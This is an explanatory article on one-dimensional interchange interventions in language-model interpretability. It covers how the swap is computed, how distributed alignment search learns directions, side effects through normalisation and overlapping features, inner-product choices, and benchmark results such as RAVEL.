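# Swapping one learned direction between two runs of a language model: what the intervention preserves and what it assumes

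## What is swapped when one direction is exchanged between two runs?

In a one-dimensional swap, also called a rank-one interchange intervention, a researcher runs a language model on one input and changes a single number partway through the computation. That number is the component of the model's internal state along one chosen direction, and its new value comes from a run on a different input. The rest of the computation continues as usual, and the researcher checks whether the model's prediction has changed.

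The experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural along a certain direction. If swapping the component along that direction changes the predicted *is* to *are* in sentence after sentence, researchers usually conclude that the direction is the feature the model uses. The strength of that inference depends a great deal on what the swap moves and how the researcher found the direction.

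### Two runs and one site

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in terms that later interpretability work has largely adopted. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Attention layers move information between token positions, while the remaining layers, called MLPs, work on each position separately. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

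Directions are worth studying because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. So if the model records "plural" somewhere, there is no reason to expect it in coordinate 412 rather than along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates.

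The simplest experiment with two runs, which researchers mostly call activation patching, copies internal states from one run into the other without singling out a direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the state at some point with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". The run that supplies the saved state is the source run, and the run being modified is the base run. The site is the layer and token position, or set of them, where the state is overwritten. Replacing the entire state at the site is called whole-state patching.

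The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can reveal. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both in English and both ask for a location, so patching between them can only reveal where the model processes the landmark. If the source prompt had been "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would have pointed to where the model stores the language of the prompt.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses whole-state patching as the reference for every learned method because patching involves no training and carries over only what the network computed at the site. But it carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that position, whether or not it is relevant to the question. A researcher who wants to transfer the subject's grammatical number without the other information about the noun needs a way to divide the state into parts.

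The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to swap a single direction. In the form that became popular in machine learning after 2022, it holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal states. What counts as a feature is less clear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines a feature broadly, as any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate in internal states. This definition is convenient, but it refers to what researchers look for and leaves open what the model uses. For a feature with two values, such as singular and plural, the hypothesis suggests that a single direction should be enough. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) gave this as a reason for building *CausalGym*, their benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, entirely on one-dimensional swaps.

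### The formula, with numbers

Let d be a vector of length one. The projection of a state h onto d is the dot product d · h, a single number that gives how far h extends along d. Write h_b for the state of the base run at the site and h_s for the state of the source run at the same site. The swap replaces h_b by

h_b + d (d · (h_s − h_b))

The swap takes the difference between the two states, measures how much of it lies along d, and adds that much of d to the base state.

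In a three-dimensional example, let d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let the base state be h_b = (1, 2, 3) and the source state be h_s = (4, 1, −2). The base state's projection onto d is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source state's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The difference is 1, so the swap adds d once to the base state, giving (1.6, 2.8, 3). The new state's projection onto d is 0.96 + 2.24 = 3.2, which matches the source state's.

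The swap leaves every component at right angles to d unchanged. The third coordinate is still 3, although the source has −2 there. The direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0) is also at right angles to d, and the projection onto it stays at 0.4. A single coordinate can still move away from the source's value. The second rises from 2 to 2.8, although the source has 1, because the swap changes the first two coordinates together along d.

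Replacing d with −d does not change the swap, because the projection and the vector it multiplies both change sign and the two minus signs cancel. The swap therefore identifies a line through the space but no orientation along it. To learn which end of the line stands for the plural, a researcher has to look at where singular and plural inputs fall. The length of d does matter, because doubling it would make the same formula add four times as much.

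Two other common interventions also act along a single direction and are easy to confuse with the swap. Steering adds a fixed vector to the state. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), a state x becomes x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Deletion, usually called directional ablation, subtracts the state's own component along d, leaving a projection of zero. With d as the steering vector and a strength of 2, the operations change the example's base state as follows.

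| Operation | New state | Projection onto d | Uses a source run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 3) | 2.2 | no |
| One-dimensional swap | (1.6, 2.8, 3) | 3.2 | yes |
| Whole-state patching | (4, 1, −2) | 3.2 | yes |
| Steering, adding 2d | (2.2, 3.6, 3) | 4.2 | no |
| Deletion | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) | 0 | no |

Steering pushes every input by the same amount, including inputs that already lie far along the direction. The sign matters in steering, since adding −d pushes the other way. Steering is mainly used to change what a model writes. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues (2023) obtained their vector from one pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting one prompt's internal states from the other's. A later method, also used in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), averages such differences over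 many pairs.

Deletion sets the component along the direction to zero for every input, but zero may not mean "feature absent". The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) includes a variant that instead sets the component to its average over examples without the feature.

The swap is more conservative than either. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that interchange interventions use only values that actual inputs produce. In a one-dimensional swap, this is true of the swapped number but may not be true of the resulting vector. The vector (1.6, 2.8, 3) is not the state of either run and may not occur in any run.

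### How training finds the direction

The formula works with any unit vector, so the hard part is finding one worth swapping. The leading method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier studies that swapped only part of a state had mostly swapped groups of neurons (coordinates of the state), and had searched for these groups by brute force.

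A toy network from the DAS paper shows how swapping single neurons can miss a variable that the network encodes along another direction. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden state is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and its output is "true" when the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. When the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), the hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from the source to the base should make the answer true. But the copy produces (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays false. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which does encode the first input, produces (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

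DAS searches for such a direction by gradient descent. The researcher picks a site and freezes the model's weights, so training changes only the direction. Each training pair has a counterfactual label, which is the output the model should give after the swap if the hypothesis is right. The label is computed with a small hand-written algorithm that the model is hypothesized to follow. In one task Geiger and colleagues used, the answer is true if two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, and false otherwise. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), where only the left pair is equal, and the source is (D, E, F, F), where only the right pair is equal. The answer to each is false. If only the variable "left pair equal" is taken from the source, both pairs in the base input count as unequal, so the label is *true*, which neither run gives on its own. In the simpler tasks of most linguistic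 studies, the label is just the word that is correct for the source sentence.

Training starts from a random direction d. For each pair, the procedure runs the source input and stores its state at the site, runs the base input as far as the site, performs the swap with the current d, and lets the run finish. It then computes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the modified run gives to the counterfactual label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The procedure traces the gradient of this loss back through the frozen layers above the site and uses it to turn d slightly so that the label becomes more probable. It then moves to the next batch of pairs.

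Learning a direction doesn't take much data. Arora and colleagues used 400 training pairs per task and tested on 100 others. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained for 100 steps with four pairs per step, using only sentences that the model already handled correctly. Both groups trained a separate direction for every combination of layer and position they examined, so one study yields many candidate directions per task.

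However, the loss falls whenever the swap makes the counterfactual label more probable, through whatever mechanism. It contains no term for what the model does with the direction when nobody intervenes.

### Directions found without running the swap

Several older techniques also produce a vector that can be used in the formula, but they choose it without running the intervention. The simplest, difference of means, subtracts the average state of the singular inputs from the average state of the plural inputs and scales the result to length one. A linear probe is a classifier trained to distinguish the two classes using a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, and its weights form a direction. Principal component analysis ignores the labels and finds the direction along which the states vary most, which researchers hope is also the variation of interest. The gradient of the output with respect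 to the state gives the direction in which a tiny change to the state would change the output fastest, whether or not real inputs differ along it.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared such methods on short film reviews built from a template with positive or negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT2-small, an early open model, the directions found by the probe and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means identical directions. The DAS direction had a similarity of 87.1% with the probe's, and a random vector had a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of them. They concluded that the methods found noisy approximations of the same direction.

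That reading now seems too lenient. A cosine of 87% corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, so a unit vector at that angle has a component of about one half perpendicular to the other direction. That component matters because it may not be noise. Tanyel and Ayvaz group the methods by what each objective requires of the intervention's effect. A probe is fitted to the states and DAS to the effect, although textbooks class both as supervised methods. The output gradient depends on the output but, like the probe, it doesn't account for what the swap will do. There is no particular reason to expect two objectives this different to give exactly the same direction.

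A direction that distinguishes inputs well can still be a poor means of controlling the output. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which studies deleting directions at a model's last layer, reports that the direction that best distinguished inputs was the least effective one to delete.

### Scoring the outcome

A swap changes a whole distribution over next words, and researchers boil this down in one of two ways.

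Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the modified run gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. If the swap should turn *is* into *are* on ten pairs and does so on eight, the IIA is 0.8. What counts as a poor score depends on the pairs. When the counterfactual label always differs from the base run's answer, a swap that does nothing scores 0. In the task with matching pairs of objects, where the label is sometimes true and sometimes false, Geiger and colleagues' failed alignments score near 0.5.

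The log odds effect measures how much the swap changes the model's preference between two words. Arora and colleagues compare only the word the base sentence calls for and the word the source sentence calls for. For example, their base sentence "The author near the senators" calls for *is*, and the source sentence "The authors near the senators" calls for *are*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untouched base run gives *is* a probability of 0.8 and *are* 0.1. The log odds of *are* over *is* are then ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. If the swap changes the probabilities to 0.6 for *are* and 0.2 for *is*, the log odds become ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The effect of the swap is the difference, 3.18, where zero would mean no effect. In practice, one averages the effect over all test pairs.

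Whether 3.18 is a large change depends on how far apart the two runs' log odds were to begin with. The total effect, T, measures that distance as the change in the same log odds when the whole input is replaced with the source input. If the source run gives *are* 0.75 and *is* 0.05, its log odds are ln 15, or 2.71, and T is 2.71 + 2.08 = 4.79. The swap has moved the log odds by 0.66 T, about two thirds of the way to the source run's value. Under IIA, this swap would count as a success because *are* is now more probable than *is*, but so would a swap that overshot and moved the log odds by 3 T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured an effect of 3.0 T for a DAS direction on one film-review task in a small model.

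### From activation patching to the rank-one swap

The idea of setting an internal variable to the value it would have had under another input comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Several groups began applying it to neural networks around 2020, usually under a new name. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as names for more or less the same technique. Researchers have since used it to find where models store facts, to study gender bias and to trace circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) still describes it as a central experimental tool of the field, while arguing that the evidence it provides has limits.

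DAS brought learned directions into this practice in 2023. On the task with matching pairs of objects, its best alignment reached an IIA of 1.00, against 0.60 for the best group of neurons found by brute-force search, though that alignment used subspaces of several dimensions. Later that year, Tigges and colleagues used the one-dimensional form to study sentiment, calling it "directional activation patching". Objections also began that year, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a learned direction can produce the predicted output through a part of the state that the model does not normally use.

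The rank-one version of DAS became something like a standard tool in linguistics. *CausalGym* had ranked DAS as the most effective of seven methods, though later work interprets that ranking quite differently. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) then used the rank-one version in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* to study sentences with a displaced object. "I know who the man liked" is complete, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as *him*. The researchers trained a direction to control whether the model expects an object in one construction, then swapped along it in others, including relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). The effect carried over far more strongly to these constructions than to two control tasks, which they took as evidence that the model processes the constructions with shared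 mechanisms.

In 2026 Boguraev and colleagues extended the approach to fifteen languages and four open models of one to four billion parameters, which is small by present standards. A direction trained on subject-verb agreement in one language, for example, also shifted the verb in others, and the effect was larger when the two languages had similar syntax. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses DAS to study how models learn displaced objects from amounts of text closer to what a child hears.

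Both the inference and the method are still unsettled, even among the researchers who use DAS most. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAS can pass its own test by linking two directions that are unrelated in the model's ordinary computation. Boguraev and Mahowald, who worked on both transfer studies, also worked on this paper.

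## What does the swap leave unchanged, and what does it disturb?

Rearranging the formula for the swap shows which part of the new state comes from which run:

(h_b − d (d · h_b)) + d (d · h_s)

The part in brackets is the base state without its component along d, and the last term is the source state's component along d, so the swap leaves the projection onto any direction orthogonal to d unchanged. If the model's states have 4,096 coordinates, one can pick 4,095 mutually orthogonal directions along which the base run's values stay the same.

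The swap is also the shortest edit that gives the base state the source's projection onto d, because any movement at right angles to d adds length without changing that projection. The edit's length is |d · (h_s − h_b)|. This equals the distance between the two states times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between d and their difference, so it cannot exceed that distance. In the earlier example, the states differ by (3, −1, −5), which has length 5.92, and the swap moves the base state by 1.

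All of this follows from algebra, so it holds for a random d as well as for one trained with DAS. Whether the swap preserves the rest of the information in the state depends on how later layers use that state.

### Normalisation carries the change into every coordinate

Most current models rescale the residual stream before an attention layer or MLP reads it. The Llama and Gemma model families use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides each coordinate by the square root of the average squared coordinate, and the swap changes that divisor.

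In the example, the base state (1, 2, 3) has length 3.74 and the swapped state (1.6, 2.8, 3) has length 4.40. The third coordinate is 3 in both, but after normalisation it is 1.39 in the untouched run and 1.18 in the modified one, about 15% lower. Every other component at right angles to d shrinks by the same factor. Their ratios to one another stay the same, but a feature that only just activated a neuron in the next MLP may no longer do so.

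The swap changes the state's squared length by s² − b², where b and s are the base and source projections onto d. Here the squared length rises by 10.24 − 4.84 = 5.4, from 14 to 19.4. The length doesn't change when the feature's two values are equally far from zero on opposite sides, and it changes little when the component along d is a small part of a large state. With invented but more realistic numbers, a state of length 100 whose projection goes from 2 to 10 ends up with length 100.5. The length can change more if d overlaps one of the few outlier dimensions that account for much of the variance in transformer states (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026, *Concepts Whisper*).

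After the swap, the length of the base run's state may not lie between the original lengths of the base and source states. For example, if the base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (0, 1), a swap along the second axis gives (1, 1), which is longer than either. A swap along the first axis gives (0, 0), which has length zero.

Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing by their spread. In the example, the swap raises the average from 2 to 2.47, so the untouched third coordinate is only 0.53 above it instead of 1. The spread also shrinks, from 0.82 to 0.62, which partly offsets this. After normalisation, the third coordinate is 0.86 instead of 1.22, a drop of about 30%.

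### Components that read along other directions

An attention head or MLP neuron takes the dot product of the state with weight vectors of its own. Let u be one of these. Leaving normalisation aside, the swap changes the component's reading by

(u · d)(d · (h_s − h_b))

This is zero only if u is at right angles to d or the two runs already agree along d. A component that reads the second coordinate of the example has u = (0, 1, 0), so u · d is 0.8. Its reading moves away from the source run's value, although the swap moves the state towards the source along d. So a one-dimensional swap does not necessarily bring every later computation closer to the source run.

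How much this matters depends on how strongly the directions in a trained model overlap. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues give the baseline for random directions in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A component that reads along a direction unrelated to d would typically register one or two per cent of the swapped amount. That is little for one component, but a model has a great many components, and very few will register exactly nothing. Related features can overlap far more than random directions do. If a model has more features than dimensions, some of them must overlap, because n dimensions allow at most n mutually orthogonal directions.

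### Other features leak in from the source

Overlap between feature directions also means that the value the swap takes from the source run mixes features. Suppose the model represents two features along f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. A state with amounts a₁ and a₂ of the two features is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, and its projection onto f₁ is a₁ + 0.5a₂.

Now suppose d = f₁, and the source run has the same amount of f₁ as the base run but one more unit of f₂. The states differ by f₂, whose projection onto d is 0.5, so the swap adds half a unit of f₁ to the base run. If f₁ stood for "plural" and f₂ for "animate", swapping from one singular noun to another could push the model towards a plural verb only because the source noun refers to a person and the base noun to a thing.

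A researcher could change d to (0.87, −0.5), which is at right angles to f₂. The swap then changes nothing when the source run differs only in f₂. But when the source has one more unit of f₁, the swap adds (0.75, −0.43), which equals f₁ − 0.5f₂. It transfers the full unit of f₁ but also removes half a unit of f₂, even though the two runs had the same amount of it.

No choice of d avoids both problems unless the features are orthogonal. To see why, suppose the features f₁, …, f_k are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

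- The swap adds a multiple of d to the state. It changes the amount of f₁ and nothing else only if d is parallel to f₁.
- The swap measures the difference between the runs by its dot product with d. Differences in the other features have no influence only if d · f_j = 0 for every other feature f_j.
- Both conditions together require f₁ · f_j = 0 for every other f_j. Conversely, if f₁ is orthogonal to all the others, d = f₁/|f₁| satisfies both.

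The other features may overlap with one another. But to swap each feature cleanly in turn, a researcher needs every pair of features to be orthogonal, or else has to read along one vector and write along another.

### After the site

The swap exactly preserves the rest of the state only at the site where it is applied. The next layer computes nonlinear functions of the changed state and can add its output along any direction, so information about the base input that was intact at the site may be altered one layer later. Attention also carries the change to later token positions. The swap itself leaves other positions as the base run computed them, and they may hold copies of the value the researcher meant to replace. For example, the subject's grammatical number may have reached the position where the model predicts the verb before the swap takes place.

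The swap may also put the model in a state that no input produces. Suppose the base input is about Paris, the source input is about Tokyo, and the swap transfers only the continent. The model is then in the state for a city that is in both France and Asia. When attributes are correlated in the world, a swap that isolates one of them more precisely produces a less realistic combination. Some of these states are harmless, but others activate pathways that are otherwise hidden, an effect for which Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Grant and colleagues (2026).

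### Right angles depend on the inner product

So far, "at right angles" has meant that the ordinary dot product is zero. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that we have no reason to expect training to make this notion of angle match the meaning of the features.

Their argument concerns the last step of a language model. The model has an unembedding vector for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores each word by the dot product of that vector with the final state. If two words have unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the final state is (2, 1), their scores are 3 and 1. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving the first coordinate of every final state changes the word vectors to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the state to (1, 1), but the scores are still 3 and 1. The two word vectors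 were at right angles before, and now their cosine is 0.6. Applying any invertible matrix A to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the states also preserves the scores. The training loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it is the same for all of these versions.

The freedom to change coordinates also separates two kinds of vector that look identical in code. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a displacement, which is added to a state, from a probe, which measures a state. If a change of coordinates turns each state h into Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. If A doubles the first coordinate, for example, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) and the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into displacements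 consistently under all such changes. An inner product gives a rule, but that rule is consistent only under changes that preserve the inner product. The one-dimensional swap assumes the ordinary inner product because it uses d both as a probe, to measure the difference along d, and as a displacement, when it adds a multiple of d.

How much a model's internal vectors can be transformed without changing its behaviour depends on where they are in the model. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product, so stretching all queries and shrinking all keys to match doesn't change the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues conclude that claims about angles among queries or keys describe one choice of parameters, not the function the model computes. Stretching queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream. Root-mean-square normalisation in the residual stream depends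 on a vector's ordinary length, which a general stretch would alter, whereas rotations preserve both lengths and angles. Angles in the residual stream are therefore better defined, but this doesn't imply that features with separate meanings lie at right angles.

Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product so that they do. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English versus French and male versus female are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not. A causal inner product is one under which all separable concepts are orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that learning one concept's value for a randomly chosen vocabulary word gives no information about a separable concept: knowing that a word is French reveals little about whether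 it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The assumption doesn't fix the answer completely. It leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to one, conceding that they have no principle for the choice.

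Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, which makes them vary equally in all directions. It also gives a writing vector for each reading vector. The reading vector for gender, which measures gender in the final state, is the average difference between the unembedding vectors in pairs such as "queen" and "king" or "actress" and "actor". Multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the writing vector, which is added to the state to change gender. In tests on LLaMA-2 7B, adding this writing vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the relative likelihood of "King" and "king".

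The same study compared 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and language pairs. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The ordinary inner product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers, but under it the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped strongly with many concepts it should be separable from. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal one still worked.

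Later tests have weakened the case for this specific inner product. Golechha and colleagues applied the same whitening in Gemma-2B to concepts that should not be orthogonal. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions, and so did categories of random, unrelated objects. The pattern persisted when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors. Whitening pushes the word vectors towards mutual orthogonality, and most random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so a near-zero inner product is poor evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

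The exceptions to orthogonality may be more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three newer models. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, though they acknowledge that whitening alone could produce this. The remaining overlaps followed known similarities between languages, which we would not expect from random geometry.

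Acharya and colleagues ran a sharper test on 17 models and four language pairs. They tested whether whitening helps transfer a concept's direction between languages, using both the true covariance matrix and fake matrices with the same variances along random axes. Whitening with the true matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fakes did so in 51.0%. Any benefit therefore came from damping the high-variance directions, whatever their meaning. In an earlier result that favoured whitening, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, networks that break each vector down into a few active features, found no meaningful features in unembedding vectors without whitening. This could equally be an effect of damping, since the paper has no comparison against fake matrices.

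One finding by Acharya and colleagues does fit the idea of separate reading and writing vectors. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly in high-variance directions, whereas differences between the model's states for the same kinds of concept lay mostly in low-variance ones. Multiplying a vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ also shifts it from high-variance directions toward low-variance ones.

So the argument that ordinary right angles need not separate features is sound, but the proposed replacement has weaker support. It also would not apply directly to most swaps, because Park and colleagues derived it for the final state and leave the question of intermediate layers open. A researcher can learn little from cosines about what a swap in layer 16 disturbs, and has to check the model's behaviour.

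### Do other attributes survive?

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for checking whether a swap changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others unchanged. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and each entity has at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Suppose a method identifies part of the model's state as holding the continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" as the base input, replaces that part of the state with its value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city", and expects the answer to become "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

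The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the source's value. The Iso (isolation) score is the share in which the other attributes keep the base's value. The overall Disentangle score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on prompts it usually answered correctly, and made the swap at the last token of the entity's name. One set of tests used entities that were not in the method's training data, and another used prompt wordings that were not in it.

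Whole-state patching scored 40.5 on new entities and 39.5 on new wordings. It has little room to score higher, because it makes the same replacement whichever attribute the researcher is testing. If the new state carries over everything about Tokyo, Cause is 100 and Iso is 0, and if it carries over nothing, the scores are reversed. The average is 50 either way, and any answer that matches neither city lowers it. Only cases in which the two cities share a value, such as two cities in Europe, can raise the score without any separation of attributes.

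DAS scored 56.5 and 57.3. Its ordinary training objective rewards only the change in the target attribute, so Huang and colleagues added a second term that rewards keeping the others. This multi-task version, MDAS, scored 60.1 and 65.6, the best of the eight methods they compared. The averages hide a large difference in how the two versions work, which shows in the scores for cities not seen in training:

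| Attribute swapped | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

When DAS swapped the country, the model named the new country in 84% of cases, but its other answers about the city survived in only 30%, even though the swap left everything orthogonal to the swapped part intact at the site. MDAS kept 83% of the other answers, but its changes succeeded less often.

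Some lost answers are not the method's fault. If a swap leads the model to treat Paris as a Japanese city, "Asia" is a sensible answer to a question about its continent, yet the benchmark counts it as a failure. Time-zone labels often begin with a continent's name, as in "Europe/Moscow", so those two attributes are tied together in the output itself. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, as were latitude and longitude. They see this as a sign of how the model organises its knowledge, and it is reasonable evidence, though all five methods select linear parts of a single state and could share a limitation. The layer also mattered, with Iso for the country attribute under MDAS rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

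*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on two newer models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, with three of the city attributes. Half of the base prompts asked about the swapped attribute and half about another, so an intervention that always changes the answer fails on half of them. At the best layer in Gemma-2, DAS scored 85 for continent, 67 for country and 70 for language, while whole-state patching scored 62, 57 and 56. The margins in Llama-3.1 were similar.

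These results are the main argument for swapping only part of the state. Swapping a well-chosen part can sometimes transfer a city's continent without its language. Whole-state patching cannot do this, though it can show that a site carries information about the city. But the parts that worked in RAVEL were much larger than a single direction. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096 for DAS and MDAS, and those with 512 or 2,048 dimensions scored better overall for most attributes.

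## What must be true of a feature for one direction to hold it?

The subspaces that separated a city's attributes in RAVEL had hundreds of dimensions, while most work on grammar uses only one. The features themselves partly explain the difference. A one-dimensional swap can transfer a feature cleanly only if the way the model encodes it meets several conditions, and any of these can fail while the others hold.

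| Assumption | What failure would look like |
|---|---|
| The model encodes the feature linearly, so that some set of directions holds its value | No linear subspace transfers the feature without also transferring something else |
| One number captures the value | The swap works between some values and fails between others |
| The same line serves all inputs | A direction trained on one kind of sentence does little on another |
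| A number along the line means the same in the base and source runs | The swap changes the output reliably, but to the wrong answer |
| The feature sits at the chosen site when later layers use it | The swap does nothing there but works at another layer or token |

Similarly, Yao and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses, though they sort its members by which representations each one treats as the same.

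### Why two values are easiest

Suppose the state at the site is r + v(z), where z is the feature's value, v(z) is the vector the model adds for that value, and r is everything else. Take a source run that differs from the base run only in having the value t. The swap produces

r + v(z) + d (d · (v(t) − v(z)))

This equals the source's state, r + v(t), only if v(t) − v(z) is parallel to d. The swap is exact between all values only if the vectors v(z) all lie on one line parallel to d.

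A feature with two values, such as singular and plural, always meets this condition because any two points lie on a line, and the right d runs from one to the other. It remains open whether that direction is the same for every input.

Some languages have more than two values for grammatical number. Arabic has a dual, used for exactly two things, as well as a singular and a plural. Boguraev and colleagues point out that this could disrupt a direction learned from English. Their method might detect the weaker transfer, but it would not identify the dual as part of the mechanism.

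Three or more values can still lie on one line if they have a natural order. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists latitude, longitude and the release dates of books among the features with evidence for a linear representation. There is no obvious reason for unordered values to lie on a line. If a model keeps k values equally far apart, they span k − 1 dimensions. Three such values form a triangle, which spans two dimensions, and twenty equally spaced names would span nineteen.

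A feature that spans several dimensions may consist of one-dimensional parts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts. Dog breeds might be parts that are never active together, each with its own direction. Changing a poodle into a beagle would then take two one-dimensional swaps, one to remove the poodle and one to add the beagle, but each direction would mean something by itself.

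### Days of the week on a circle

Days of the week are the standard example of an irreducible feature. Put Monday at (1, 0) on a circle of radius one and space the other days evenly around it. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), Friday at (−0.90, −0.43), Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Swapping only the horizontal coordinate has these effects:

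| Base | Source | New point | Distance from centre | Nearest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | (−0.90, 0) | 0.90 | Thursday and Friday, tied |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.78) | 0.81 | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Saturday | (−0.22, 0.78) | 0.81 | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Monday | (1, 0.78) | 1.27 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Sunday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1 | Tuesday |

Wednesday and Saturday have the same horizontal coordinate, so they give the same result as sources. Sunday and Tuesday also share a horizontal coordinate, so a swap between them changes nothing. Every swap along this axis that changes the state lands off the circle. To stay on it, the horizontal coordinate would have to change only in sign, and no two of the seven days have opposite horizontal coordinates.

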